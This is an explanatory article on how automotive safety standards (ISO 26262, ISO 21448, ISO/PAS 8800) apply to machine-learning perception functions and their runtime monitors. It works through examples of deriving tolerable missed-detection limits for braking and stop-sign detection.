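# Dividing safety requirements between machine-learning functions and their monitors in road vehicles

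## What is being divided, and the standards that govern it

Road vehicles use machine learning for a growing number of functions that can injure people when they go wrong, from detecting pedestrians to estimating how much charge a battery holds. A learned function sometimes gives a wrong output even though nothing in it is broken. Developers therefore divide the safety requirements between the function and its monitors, which are separate parts that detect its errors and trigger a safe reaction. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to this work: ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers systems that cause harm without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence.

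### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In a car that brakes by itself when someone steps into the road, for example, a camera behind the windscreen sends images to a neural network trained on labelled street scenes. The network marks likely pedestrians in each image and gives each one a confidence score. Post-processing, which is ordinary code, drops the weak candidates and tracks the rest from image to image. A planner compares their positions with the car's path and commands the brakes if a collision is close. The network and the processing around it form the *primary function*, the part that does the job in normal operation.

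A *monitor* runs alongside the primary function. It watches the function, its inputs or its effects, and signals when the function's output should not be trusted. For example, it might compare the list of detected pedestrians with radar echoes. When the monitor signals, a fallback takes over and brings the car to a *safe state*, an operating mode without unreasonable risk, such as a reduced speed or a controlled stop. ISO 26262 uses the wider term *safety mechanism* for any technical measure that detects, controls or tolerates faults, including monitors and their reactions.

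The detector has several *failure modes*, or ways of being wrong. It can miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there, or put a real one in the wrong place. A miss endangers the pedestrian, while a phantom pedestrian on a motorway makes the car brake hard, which endangers the people in the car behind. A monitor that brakes whenever it finds a discrepancy would reduce the harm from misses but increase the harm from phantom detections.

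This arrangement is attractive because the monitor can be much simpler than the component it checks, and engineers know how to build simple components to a high standard. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) apply it to a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge. A conventional monitor uses voltage and temperature to block the estimate before an error can lead to thermal runaway, the self-heating that ends in fire. They require that the monitor be able to intervene however the complex component fails. If it cannot, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements.

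That condition is much harder to meet on the road than in the battery pack. Voltage and temperature bear directly on whether a cell is about to overheat, but no comparably simple measurement reveals that a camera system has missed a child. A monitor's *diagnostic coverage* is the share of hazardous errors of a given kind that it catches in time. Responsibility for the remaining errors stays with the network.

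### From hazard to requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 starts from the whole vehicle. Part 3 of the current edition (ISO, 2018) requires engineers to define the item (the vehicle-level function under study), analyse its hazards and write a functional safety concept. For the pedestrian brake, the chain might run as follows, with illustrative figures.

- **Hazard:** the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path.
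- **Safety goal**, the top-level requirement that answers the hazard: the car shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- **Functional safety requirement**, which states what must happen but not which component does it: the system shall detect a loss of pedestrian detection and reduce speed before a collision becomes unavoidable.
- **Technical safety requirement**, which states how the design achieves the goal, in terms specific enough for one component: the radar comparison shall flag any object in the path that is missing from the detector's list within 200 milliseconds.

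The division between function and monitor is worked out at the technical level. The time limit there comes from the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time from a fault or error to the hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres every second, so detection, signalling and braking must all fit within a very short interval.

Each hazardous event is also rated on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death). Exposure, the likelihood of being in a situation where the failure would matter, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C1 (nearly everyone involved could avert the harm) to C3 (the harm is difficult or impossible to avert). The combination of ratings gives either an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest),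 or *QM* ("quality management"), which means that ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL and ordinary quality processes suffice.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
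| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Missing a pedestrian in town can be fatal, so the severity is S3. If the team counts all driving on streets with people at the kerb, exposure is E4. In a car without a driver, nobody on board can correct the miss, so controllability is C3 and the result is ASIL D. If an attentive driver is at the wheel and can brake unaided, the team may be able to argue for C2 or even C1, which would give ASIL C or B respectively. The same network can therefore have quite different safety requirements in a driver-assistance system and in a robotaxi.

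An ASIL determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test whatever implements a requirement; it is not a failure rate. Requirements inherit the ASIL of the safety goal above them unless developers use *ASIL decomposition*, which replaces one requirement with two redundant ones that may have lower ASILs because independent elements implement them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* contains the rules for decomposition and for analysing failures that two elements share.

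### Harm without a fault

Suppose the network misses a pedestrian against low sun, although the camera and processor work and the code runs as written. ISO 26262 is little help here because it addresses malfunctioning behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, like the other parts, excludes the system's nominal performance from its scope.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming in the specification or performance of a function that can lead to hazardous behaviour. It may do no harm for years, until a *triggering condition*, a circumstance in a driving scenario such as low sun, causes it to produce a hazardous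 error.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car follows its lane too fast to stop in time. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. This results from a gap in the specification, which did not identify occluded areas as places that may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian being in such an area. A monitor that checked every component for faults would not detect any.

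Insufficiencies never vanish entirely, so developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. ISO 21448 uses *acceptance criteria* for this, which are levels of risk, often expressed as rates, below which a hazard counts as tolerable. In their example, Nolte and colleagues assume a criterion of lower net risk than human drivers in comparable conditions. Comparable conditions are those in the *operational design domain* (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Narrowing the ODD is a safety measure. For example, a car that does not drive automatically into low sun needs no monitor for low sun, but it still needs a way to recognise when the sun is low.

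ISO 21448 covers a learned function only if its safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors and processing algorithms. The main cases are emergency braking and driving automation. The standard includes foreseeable misuse by the driver but excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The battery estimator does not need situational awareness, so Skoglund and colleagues assess it under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 alone.

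### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds, and where its boundary runs

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It handles malfunctions of AI systems by adapting clauses of ISO 26262; a draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 named Parts 4, 6 and 8, on system development, software and supporting processes. It handles insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. It also adds, among other things, a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a safety life cycle, guidance on training data and a method for deriving safety requirements on AI systems. All of it applies whether AI performs the function or serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers learned monitors too.

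ISO/PAS 8800 deliberately leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. It also deliberately sets no detailed product or process requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk, because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI elements are safe enough. Nolte and colleagues note that the specification therefore takes system-level safety requirements as given and requires developers to trace them down to the AI, but offers no specific method for doing so. It doesn't tell a team how to divide requirements between a machine-learning function and its monitor.

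Under ISO/PAS 8800's definition, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, an AI model generates inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". An AI system is any item or element that uses at least one such model. Skoglund and colleagues place the AI system as a whole and the models inside it under ISO/PAS 8800. They keep the complete vehicle function, every element without AI, and the AI system's non-model components under ISO 26262. For the pedestrian brake with a rule-based planner, this gives the following division:

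| Part | Document that governs its development |
|---|---|
| Complete braking function | ISO 26262 |
| Camera, radar, brakes | ISO 26262 |
| AI system: network with its pre- and post-processing | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Pre- and post-processing in conventional code | ISO 26262 |
| Rule-based planner | ISO 26262 |
| Monitor in conventional code | ISO 26262 |
| Monitor with a learned model | ISO/PAS 8800 |

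ISO 21448 applies across the table wherever the concern is an insufficiency rather than a fault. The post-processing row includes the confidence threshold below which the code discards a candidate. This threshold is a single number in conventional software, but whether it is safe depends on how the network's scores behave. Developers who treat the network and the post-processing as separate jobs can satisfy both documents and still miss pedestrians because the threshold doesn't suit the network's scores.

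### Why learned functions make the split hard

Conventional safety engineering checks a product against its specification, but a pedestrian detector has no complete specification because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a person. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries also known as TR 5469, lists the lack of such a specification among the basic problems of verification. According to the report, where a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and engineers can show that it is compatible with safety requirements. Where no such relationship is known, the model may be neither transparent nor sufficiently complete, and the training data has to serve largely as the specification. The function then doesn't cover rare cases that are missing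 from the data.

Nolte and colleagues warn against blaming all of this on machine learning. Hand-written code would also have failed in their hidden-pedestrian example, because the gap was in the description of the world, not in the network. This matters more for dividing requirements than they suggest, because a monitor that the same team writes from the same incomplete description will have the same gap. The result is a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared cause makes the primary function and the monitor fail together, so the car loses the monitor's protection when it needs it.

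The learned model does pose a difficulty of its own, because it is opaque. Reviewers can read conventional code and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. A large network is a highly nonlinear estimator with, at the extreme, trillions of interacting parameters, and Nolte and colleagues note that a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that for most AI systems neither inspection nor formal methods can establish whether the model meets its safety requirements. They rely instead on testing, typically with a robust fallback.

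ISO 26262 sets no permitted rate for software errors, since it treats them as design mistakes for developers to prevent. It does set targets for random hardware failures, and the usual one at ASIL D is fewer than one violation of the safety goal in 100 million hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector processes ten images a second and misses a visible pedestrian in one image out of a hundred. With a pedestrian constantly in view, it produces 360 misses an hour. Most do no harm, because the tracking code can compensate for a single lost image. But misses are not independent, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one image, such as a dark coat or glare, is usually still there in the next. If they were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, too rare to matter. Extra rigour in development does not by itself bring such a function to ASIL D, which is the main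 reason developers turn to monitors.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Nearly all of these documents are under revision. Nolte and colleagues point out that product law typically requires development in line with the state of the art. Drafts therefore deserve attention before they become binding.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is the furthest along. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026, so it should close in early January 2027. BSI's *AUE/32/1*, the British committee's work list, shows Parts 7 and 9 open for public comment from the same day. Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, has a new draft title, "Product development at the item level", and BSI takes comments on it until 7 December. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the certification company UL, forecast publication in 2027. The 2018 edition applies until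 the new one is published, and the draft exempts systems already under development at that point.

The revision of ISO 21448 is at a much earlier stage. Work on the draft of a second edition began on 3 July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains current.

The 2024 specification, ISO/PAS 8800, is still the one to use, although ISO lists it as due for revision. ISO marked a proposed second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, as "abandoned" (stage code 00.98) on 16 March 2026, but work continues on a full International Standard, numbered 8800 without the "PAS". ISO registered projects for its first two parts on 7 October, and both are at an early stage. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to cover definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to cover general requirements independent of any particular AI technology. Later parts are to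 cover specific methods such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, is also preparing a technical report with worked automotive cases, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project it dates from June 2026.

*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving, and one of its annexes applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to that field. ISO published ISO/TS 5083 in April 2025 and marked it for revision that December. BSI expects drafting to begin in February 2027.

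ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a cross-industry project to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, justifies the project on the grounds that existing general standards do not comprehensively address safety-critical AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 includes requirements for non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, that is, conventional monitors. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* records that comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

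In China, parts of this framework are becoming a condition of market access. 董 (2026) reports in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* that three mandatory national standards, on emergency braking in light vehicles, combined driver assistance and automated driving, require a review of functional-safety documents alongside track and road tests. The standards refer to GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262. The article also describes how a division of duties fails in practice. A chip maker calculates its safety figures on the assumption that the chip will have an external watchdog, a simple circuit that checks whether the chip is still running properly. The customer uses an internal one instead, and the figures no longer hold in the finished system.

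## From a vehicle hazard to measurable requirements on the learned function

Developers cannot decide what a monitor must catch until they know which errors of the learned function are dangerous and how often the car can tolerate them. A safety goal doesn't specify this, and neither do many requirements derived from it in conventional ways. *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* (Schönemann, 2019) uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the causes that could lead to an unwanted event, to break down safety goals into requirements. One requirement for automated valet parking is that the system shall determine an object's velocity within its minimum required sensor range. Developers cannot test a neural network against this requirement because it doesn't specify how accurate the velocity must be or how often errors are acceptable.

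Few of the performance figures that machine-learning teams produce have a known link to harm. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give an example from an earlier template for safety cases. The template claims at the vehicle level that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and at the component level that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. It does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found little systematic work on this link, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a similar gap in aviation guidance.

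A derivation that closes the gap takes five steps:

1. Name the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as an interruption in braking.
2. Describe the scenarios in which that behaviour does harm, such as the approach to a stopped car.
3. Set the tolerable rate of harm, which is the acceptance criterion.
4. Find the pattern of errors inside the system that produces the behaviour.
5. Limit how often the component may produce that pattern.

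For each scenario, the steps combine in one product, in which the bar means "given":

crash rate = rate of the scenario × P(error pattern | scenario) × P(crash | error pattern, scenario)

The crash rates of all scenarios, plus an allowance for unidentified scenarios, must add up to less than the acceptance criterion. Each scenario's crash rate is the product of three factors: how often the scenario occurs, the probability that it produces a dangerous pattern, and the probability that the pattern leads to a crash. Field data supply the first factor. The learned function determines the second, and a later step divides the tolerable rate between the function and its monitor. The third is hard to estimate, so analysts often set it to 1, which assumes that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash.

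### How long a car can stop braking

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) carries out this derivation for a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. STEAM is the paper's model of how errors lead to harm, and its basic unit is a sequence of errors over time. A single missed detection rarely matters, because the car can brake slightly harder a moment later. MoSAFE is the paper's method for identifying dangerous sequences.

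In the example, the car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at a comfortable 1 m/s². It needs 112.5 metres to stop and should leave a gap of 5 metres. If braking stops for a while, the driving software then brakes harder to compensate, up to 8 m/s². In the model, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the interruption, unless it is already at its top speed of 15 m/s.

A limit on the total duration of interruptions covers every combination, however many there are and whenever they occur. This is because the paper proves that a single interruption at the worst moment does at least as much damage as several that add up to the same length. In the paper's simulation, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds end in a collision at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can have the same result.

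| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The severity classes apply to belted front-seat occupants of the braking car. They overstate the severity of a collision between two cars of equal mass, because each car's speed changes by only about half the impact speed. Collisions with pedestrians would need a different table.

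The 1.97-second limit follows from simple kinematics. Suppose braking is interrupted for τ seconds, starting when the car is travelling at v m/s and is v²/2 + 5 metres from the stationary vehicle. By the end of the interruption, the car has covered vτ + τ²/2 metres and is travelling at v + τ m/s. It can still stop in time if the remaining distance is at least (v + τ)²/16 metres, its braking distance at 8 m/s². The worst speed for the interruption to begin is v = 9τ/7, and the car then just manages to stop if τ = √(35/9), or 1.97 seconds. This worst case occurs late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres away.

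The same arithmetic reproduces all the other thresholds except the last. If braking stops at 6.93 m/s, 29 metres from the vehicle, the car hits it at 10.3 m/s after 3.37 seconds. The most severe class therefore begins about 0.2 seconds before the published threshold of 3.57 seconds.

### From lost braking to missed detections

To turn the limit for the brakes into a requirement on the detector, Czarnecki and Kuwajima borrow the *weakest precondition* from program verification. This is the least restrictive condition on a component's input that still guarantees a particular output. Engineers normally use it to show that a program works, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima use it to find all the input errors that lead to a given hazardous output, working backwards from the brakes one component at a time.

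With a frame every 0.1 seconds, the full braking manoeuvre lasts 150 frames, and the 1.97-second limit rounds down to 19 frames. The planner does not brake when the tracker reports nothing ahead, so each frame without a track is a frame without braking. The limit at the planner's input is therefore also 19 frames without a track.

The tracker is more tolerant of missed detections, because it drops an object only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. It never adds misses of its own, so a track that is absent for 19 frames requires at least 19 misses by the detector. Fewer than 19 missed detections in 150 frames therefore cannot cause a crash by interrupting the braking. For a crash of the highest severity, the paper gives a limit of 35, which falls to 33 with the corrected threshold.

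The limit of 19 is deliberately cautious. Many sequences with 19 misses are harmless, for instance if the misses are scattered and the tracker bridges all of them. But if developers keep the probability of the whole set low enough, the probability of the dangerous sequences within it is at least as low. The resulting requirement on the detector is stricter than road safety requires.

The backward reasoning stops at the neural network, since nobody can work out which images would make it miss a car 19 times. The last step is therefore statistical. Testers divide the operating conditions by vehicle type, pose, road layout and weather, estimate the probability of the error pattern in each group, and weight the results by how often each group occurs. ISO 21448 requires triggering conditions to be identified, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this method makes that unnecessary. The method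 may be enough to estimate a rate, but designing a monitor requires knowing the triggering conditions, because a team that does not know that low sun causes misses has no reason to monitor for it.

The analysis was tested on WISE-ADS, a complete automated-driving software stack, in a detailed simulator of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. For this car, the analysis predicted that 16 missed frames would be harmless, because the braking can absorb 7 and the tracker can bridge 9. Detections were then suppressed for 23 to 27 consecutive frames at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each length. The car never crashed at 23 frames, but it crashed in 17% of runs at 24 and in every run at 27. The prediction was low mainly because it assumed full acceleration during the interruption, while the simulated car accelerated more gently.

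They conclude that limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in any 56 consecutive frames, the time this car takes to stop, would limit the crash risk. The figure of 24 replaces a calculated limit of 16 and rests on 100 simulated runs. Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true probability of a crash with 23 missed frames could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). A team that adopts the looser figure would need many more runs with just under 24 misses.

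Different failure modes need different limits. If the car brakes 14% too weakly throughout the manoeuvre, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even at half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, well within the 5-metre gap. Errors in estimated distance or speed that only weaken the braking can therefore be quite large, provided the detector keeps detecting the vehicle.

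The limits also depend on the scenario. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car on a highway that temporarily stopped detecting the vehicle it was following. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs, partly because the controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared. The 1.97-second limit from the gentle approach would be dangerously long there. A detector that serves both scenarios has to meet the stricter limit, or the requirement has to vary with the scenario.

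Finally, the method needs interfaces that people can interpret. It works when the network outputs a list of objects, because engineers can define what a missing object is. In systems that consist mainly of neural networks, the parts exchange arrays of numbers without a readable meaning, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that their reasoning does not apply to such systems. Engineers cannot set a limit on missed detections at these interfaces, but they can still set limits on the vehicle's behaviour.

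### Stop signs: from frames to a score

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a simpler derivation for BSI, the British standards body. A network detects stop signs in camera images. The analysis starts from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then considers how many signs the car will meet, how many frames show each one and how far the car needs to stop. Three requirements on the network follow:

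- It shall detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it shall not report one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These requirements are much easier to test than a safety goal, but they do not yet control how many signs the car misses. If misses were independent, with a 5% chance in each frame, the network would miss a sign ten times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹³. But misses in successive frames are correlated, as with the pedestrian detector. Suppose the network misses the same 5% of signs in every frame, because they are faded or overgrown, and always finds the rest. It still meets the 95% requirement, yet the car drives past one stop sign in twenty. The requirement therefore allows miss probabilities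 that differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

Whether either is acceptable depends on how many missed signs are tolerable, and Hawkins gives no figure for this. Suppose a car meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one. The network may then fail on 0.2% of signs, while the car in the example above misses 25. A requirement per sign would deal with this. It would state that the network shall detect each stop sign in at least a given number of frames before the car must brake, except with a stated probability. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify the number of frames needed per sign, but the 95% requirement does not include that number.

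Testers also have to agree on what counts as a miss and how to time detections. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that a test may deliberately ignore a single missed frame if it doesn't affect the driving. If testers timestamp each detection with the moment the camera took the image, the result leaves out the computing time, even though the planner has to wait for it.

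Hawkins next translates the three requirements into a single requirement for a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across object classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently.

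A composite score of this kind can hide missed signs. A detector that never finds 8% of stop signs but finds the rest with no false alarms scores about 0.92, so it passes the 0.90 requirement but fails the 95% one. *LFA* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in object detectors while they run, notes that averaging within classes can mask individual missed objects. It therefore labels a frame as an error whenever the detector misses at least one object.

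The position requirement has a different problem. Hawkins asks developers to show that a box overlap poor enough to fail the score also fails the 1.2-metre limit. Safety depends on the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres fails the score. Otherwise a network can pass while it puts signs in the wrong place. This can easily happen with a single camera, where a box can match the sign almost perfectly in the image even though the estimated distance is wrong. Developers can use mean average precision to compare models, but they should keep the three original requirements as separate pass criteria.

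### Keeping the link in numbers

Salay and colleagues follow a stopped-car scenario from individual frames to a crash probability. Their car travels at up to 40 km/h and uses PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in laser-scanner data, at ten frames a second. They use physics and simulation to show that a 0.48-second interruption in braking can cause a crash. The tracker bridges nine missed frames, and the interruption lasts about five more, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55.

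The team then measured how often the network missed the car directly ahead, excluding all other errors. It missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 frames of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of only 67 frames of crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, the team used the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals, 6.7% and 11.0%. At these rates, if misses are independent, the probability of missing the car in at least 14 of 55 frames is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each type of scene is, the total probability is about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

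Almost 90% of that total comes from the crowded scenes because their sample is small, even though the network did slightly better in them. More test data could therefore lower the bound considerably without any change to the network. A single average over all frames would not have shown this.

Salay and colleagues assume a junction every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each, and arrive at a final probability bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, that comes to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 125 hours of driving. The true rate may be much lower, because the calculation treats every dangerous pattern as a crash, but the bound is still far too weak to show that a car without a driver is safe.

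The assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame remains the weakest point. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a network that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If this happened with one stopped car in a thousand, the probability of the dangerous pattern would be at least 10⁻³, ten times their figure. They propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars. A monitor could also contribute most with unusual cars, provided that it does not miss the same ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same limits (nine misses to lose the track and five more to crash) to the design of a runtime monitor.

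In another example, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that finds lane markings for a car travelling at 31 m/s on a US highway. The paper starts at the vehicle level, where the probability of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The probability that the perception system misjudges the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames must not exceed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Another requirement lets the tracker extrapolate lane markings from earlier frames for no more than 0.94 seconds.

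The paper states requirements on the machine-learning component in a fixed form that specifies the context, condition, metric, threshold, number of inputs, failure probability and confidence. The number of inputs matters most here because it lets a requirement limit how long an error may last. The paper also distinguishes errors that tend to persist from systematic errors, which a certain input always causes. Systematic errors are unacceptable at any probability, so developers must eliminate them and repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation.

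The link weakens when they turn these requirements into properties of the network. To allow for persistent errors, they assume that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. On that basis, the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of cases, which requires an accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate to 11.1%. They cite validation results and mitigations in the architecture, but do not say how many errors the mitigations catch. To make up the difference alone, the mitigations would have to remove about three quarters of the errors. In effect, part of the requirement has moved from the network to these mitigations.

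Two other figures need correction before anyone reuses them. The paper allows the network to report no lane marking in up to 79.8% of frames. This matches a calculation that treats 94 frames as independent (0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰), whereas the accuracy requirement assumes that errors persist. The paper also requires the mean squared error in position to be below 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the vehicle can tolerate.

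The final requirements are an accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. All three are averages, so they no longer limit the runs of consecutive errors from which the derivation began. Salay and colleagues, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima, avoid this by specifying the number of misses allowed within a window. Requirements in this form are the better basis for dividing responsibility between the function and its monitor, because a designer can check directly whether the monitor would interrupt a run of misses in time.

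### Requirements as contracts

Each of these requirements depends on conditions. The limit of 19 missed frames assumes that the brakes can deliver 8 m/s², and the stop-sign requirement assumes that 80 metres is enough to stop. A *safety contract* states such conditions together with the requirement. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as follows:

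for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A stands for the assumptions, M(i) for the system's output and G for the guarantees. If an input meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantees. For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might cover the lighting and the camera's condition. The guarantees would state how far away and how hidden a pedestrian may be and still be detected, and how many consecutive misses are tolerable. They can also require that the detector withstand small changes in the image, or that its confidence scores be reliable, so that about 80% of all detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

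No one can prove this for every image a car might meet. Burton therefore also gives a probabilistic form:

P(G | A) ≥ AC

The function must meet the guarantees on at least a share AC of the inputs that meet the assumptions, weighted by how often those inputs occur. AC is the acceptance criterion, which Burton expresses as a minimum success rate instead of a maximum risk. Testers estimate the function's success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of test inputs that meet the assumptions. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the tests match real driving, and nobody knows the distribution of real driving exactly. If each input is a single frame, the contract has the same weakness as the 95% stop-sign requirement, so it is safer to treat each whole approach to an object as one input.

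A contract can have a high success probability simply because its assumptions often fail. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, uses contracts over whole simulated drives. It computes the probability that the implication "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds" is true, and the implication is automatically true in every drive where the assumptions fail. Suppose the assumptions hold in 10% of drives and the guarantee fails in half of those. The implication is then true in 95% of all drives, but the guarantee holds in only 50% of the drives that the contract is meant to cover. Reviewers should check whether a high success probability refers to all drives or only to those where the assumptions hold.

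Contracts help to divide work because one component's guarantee can serve as the next one's assumption. The detector guarantees fewer than 19 misses in 150 frames, and the tracker and planner rely on that limit to guarantee that the car stops in time. A detector supplier can then test against the limit without access to the rest of the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that probabilistic guarantees must keep their assumptions when engineers combine them. For example, any guarantee calculated from a miss rate measured in daylight applies only to daylight.

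Some contracts support a proof instead of an estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses *perception contracts*, which give a set of possible outputs for each true state of the car. If the set contains the network's actual outputs, and the controller is safe for every member of the set, the car will provably stay in its lane. But the set has to contain the network's outputs only in some of the possible environments, and the proof does not apply in the others.

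### Why assumptions need monitors

A contract's guarantee no longer covers the output when an assumption is unmet, even though the contract has not been violated. If fog is thicker than the contract assumes for 1% of driving time, the guarantee leaves an average of 36 seconds of every hour uncovered, however strict it is. Burton notes that developers must also show that the assumptions remain valid during operation, but does not pursue the point. For some assumptions, the practical way to show this is to monitor them.

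Assumptions also tend to be easier to check than outputs. A brightness reading can show that an image is too dark, but no simple measurement reveals that the network has missed a stop sign. In Hawkins's design, the pre-processing can reject images with low light, high noise or signs of camera damage before they reach the network, and a rejection can trigger a safe state. The network's developers can then assume that it receives usable images.

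Tests can reveal further assumptions. Hawkins's network keeps its mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used for artificially altered images, but beyond that it no longer meets the requirement. Hawkins suggests that the developers might then renegotiate the requirement so that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. That would narrow the operational design domain, and the car would still have to recognise the excluded condition, as with low sun. For the car to do this, someone has to translate the limit into a visibility distance, because no sensor on the road measures haze on the scale used for the images.

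Other assumptions have nothing to do with the network. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model, road friction affects how long the car can go without braking but not the camera image. For a maximum deceleration of b m/s², with their other figures unchanged, the longest harmless interruption is √(5(b − 1)/(b + 1)) seconds. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², that is 1.58 seconds instead of 1.97, and the limit falls from 19 missed frames to 15. The detector is then less safe at the same miss rate, and checking its images or outputs would not reveal the change.

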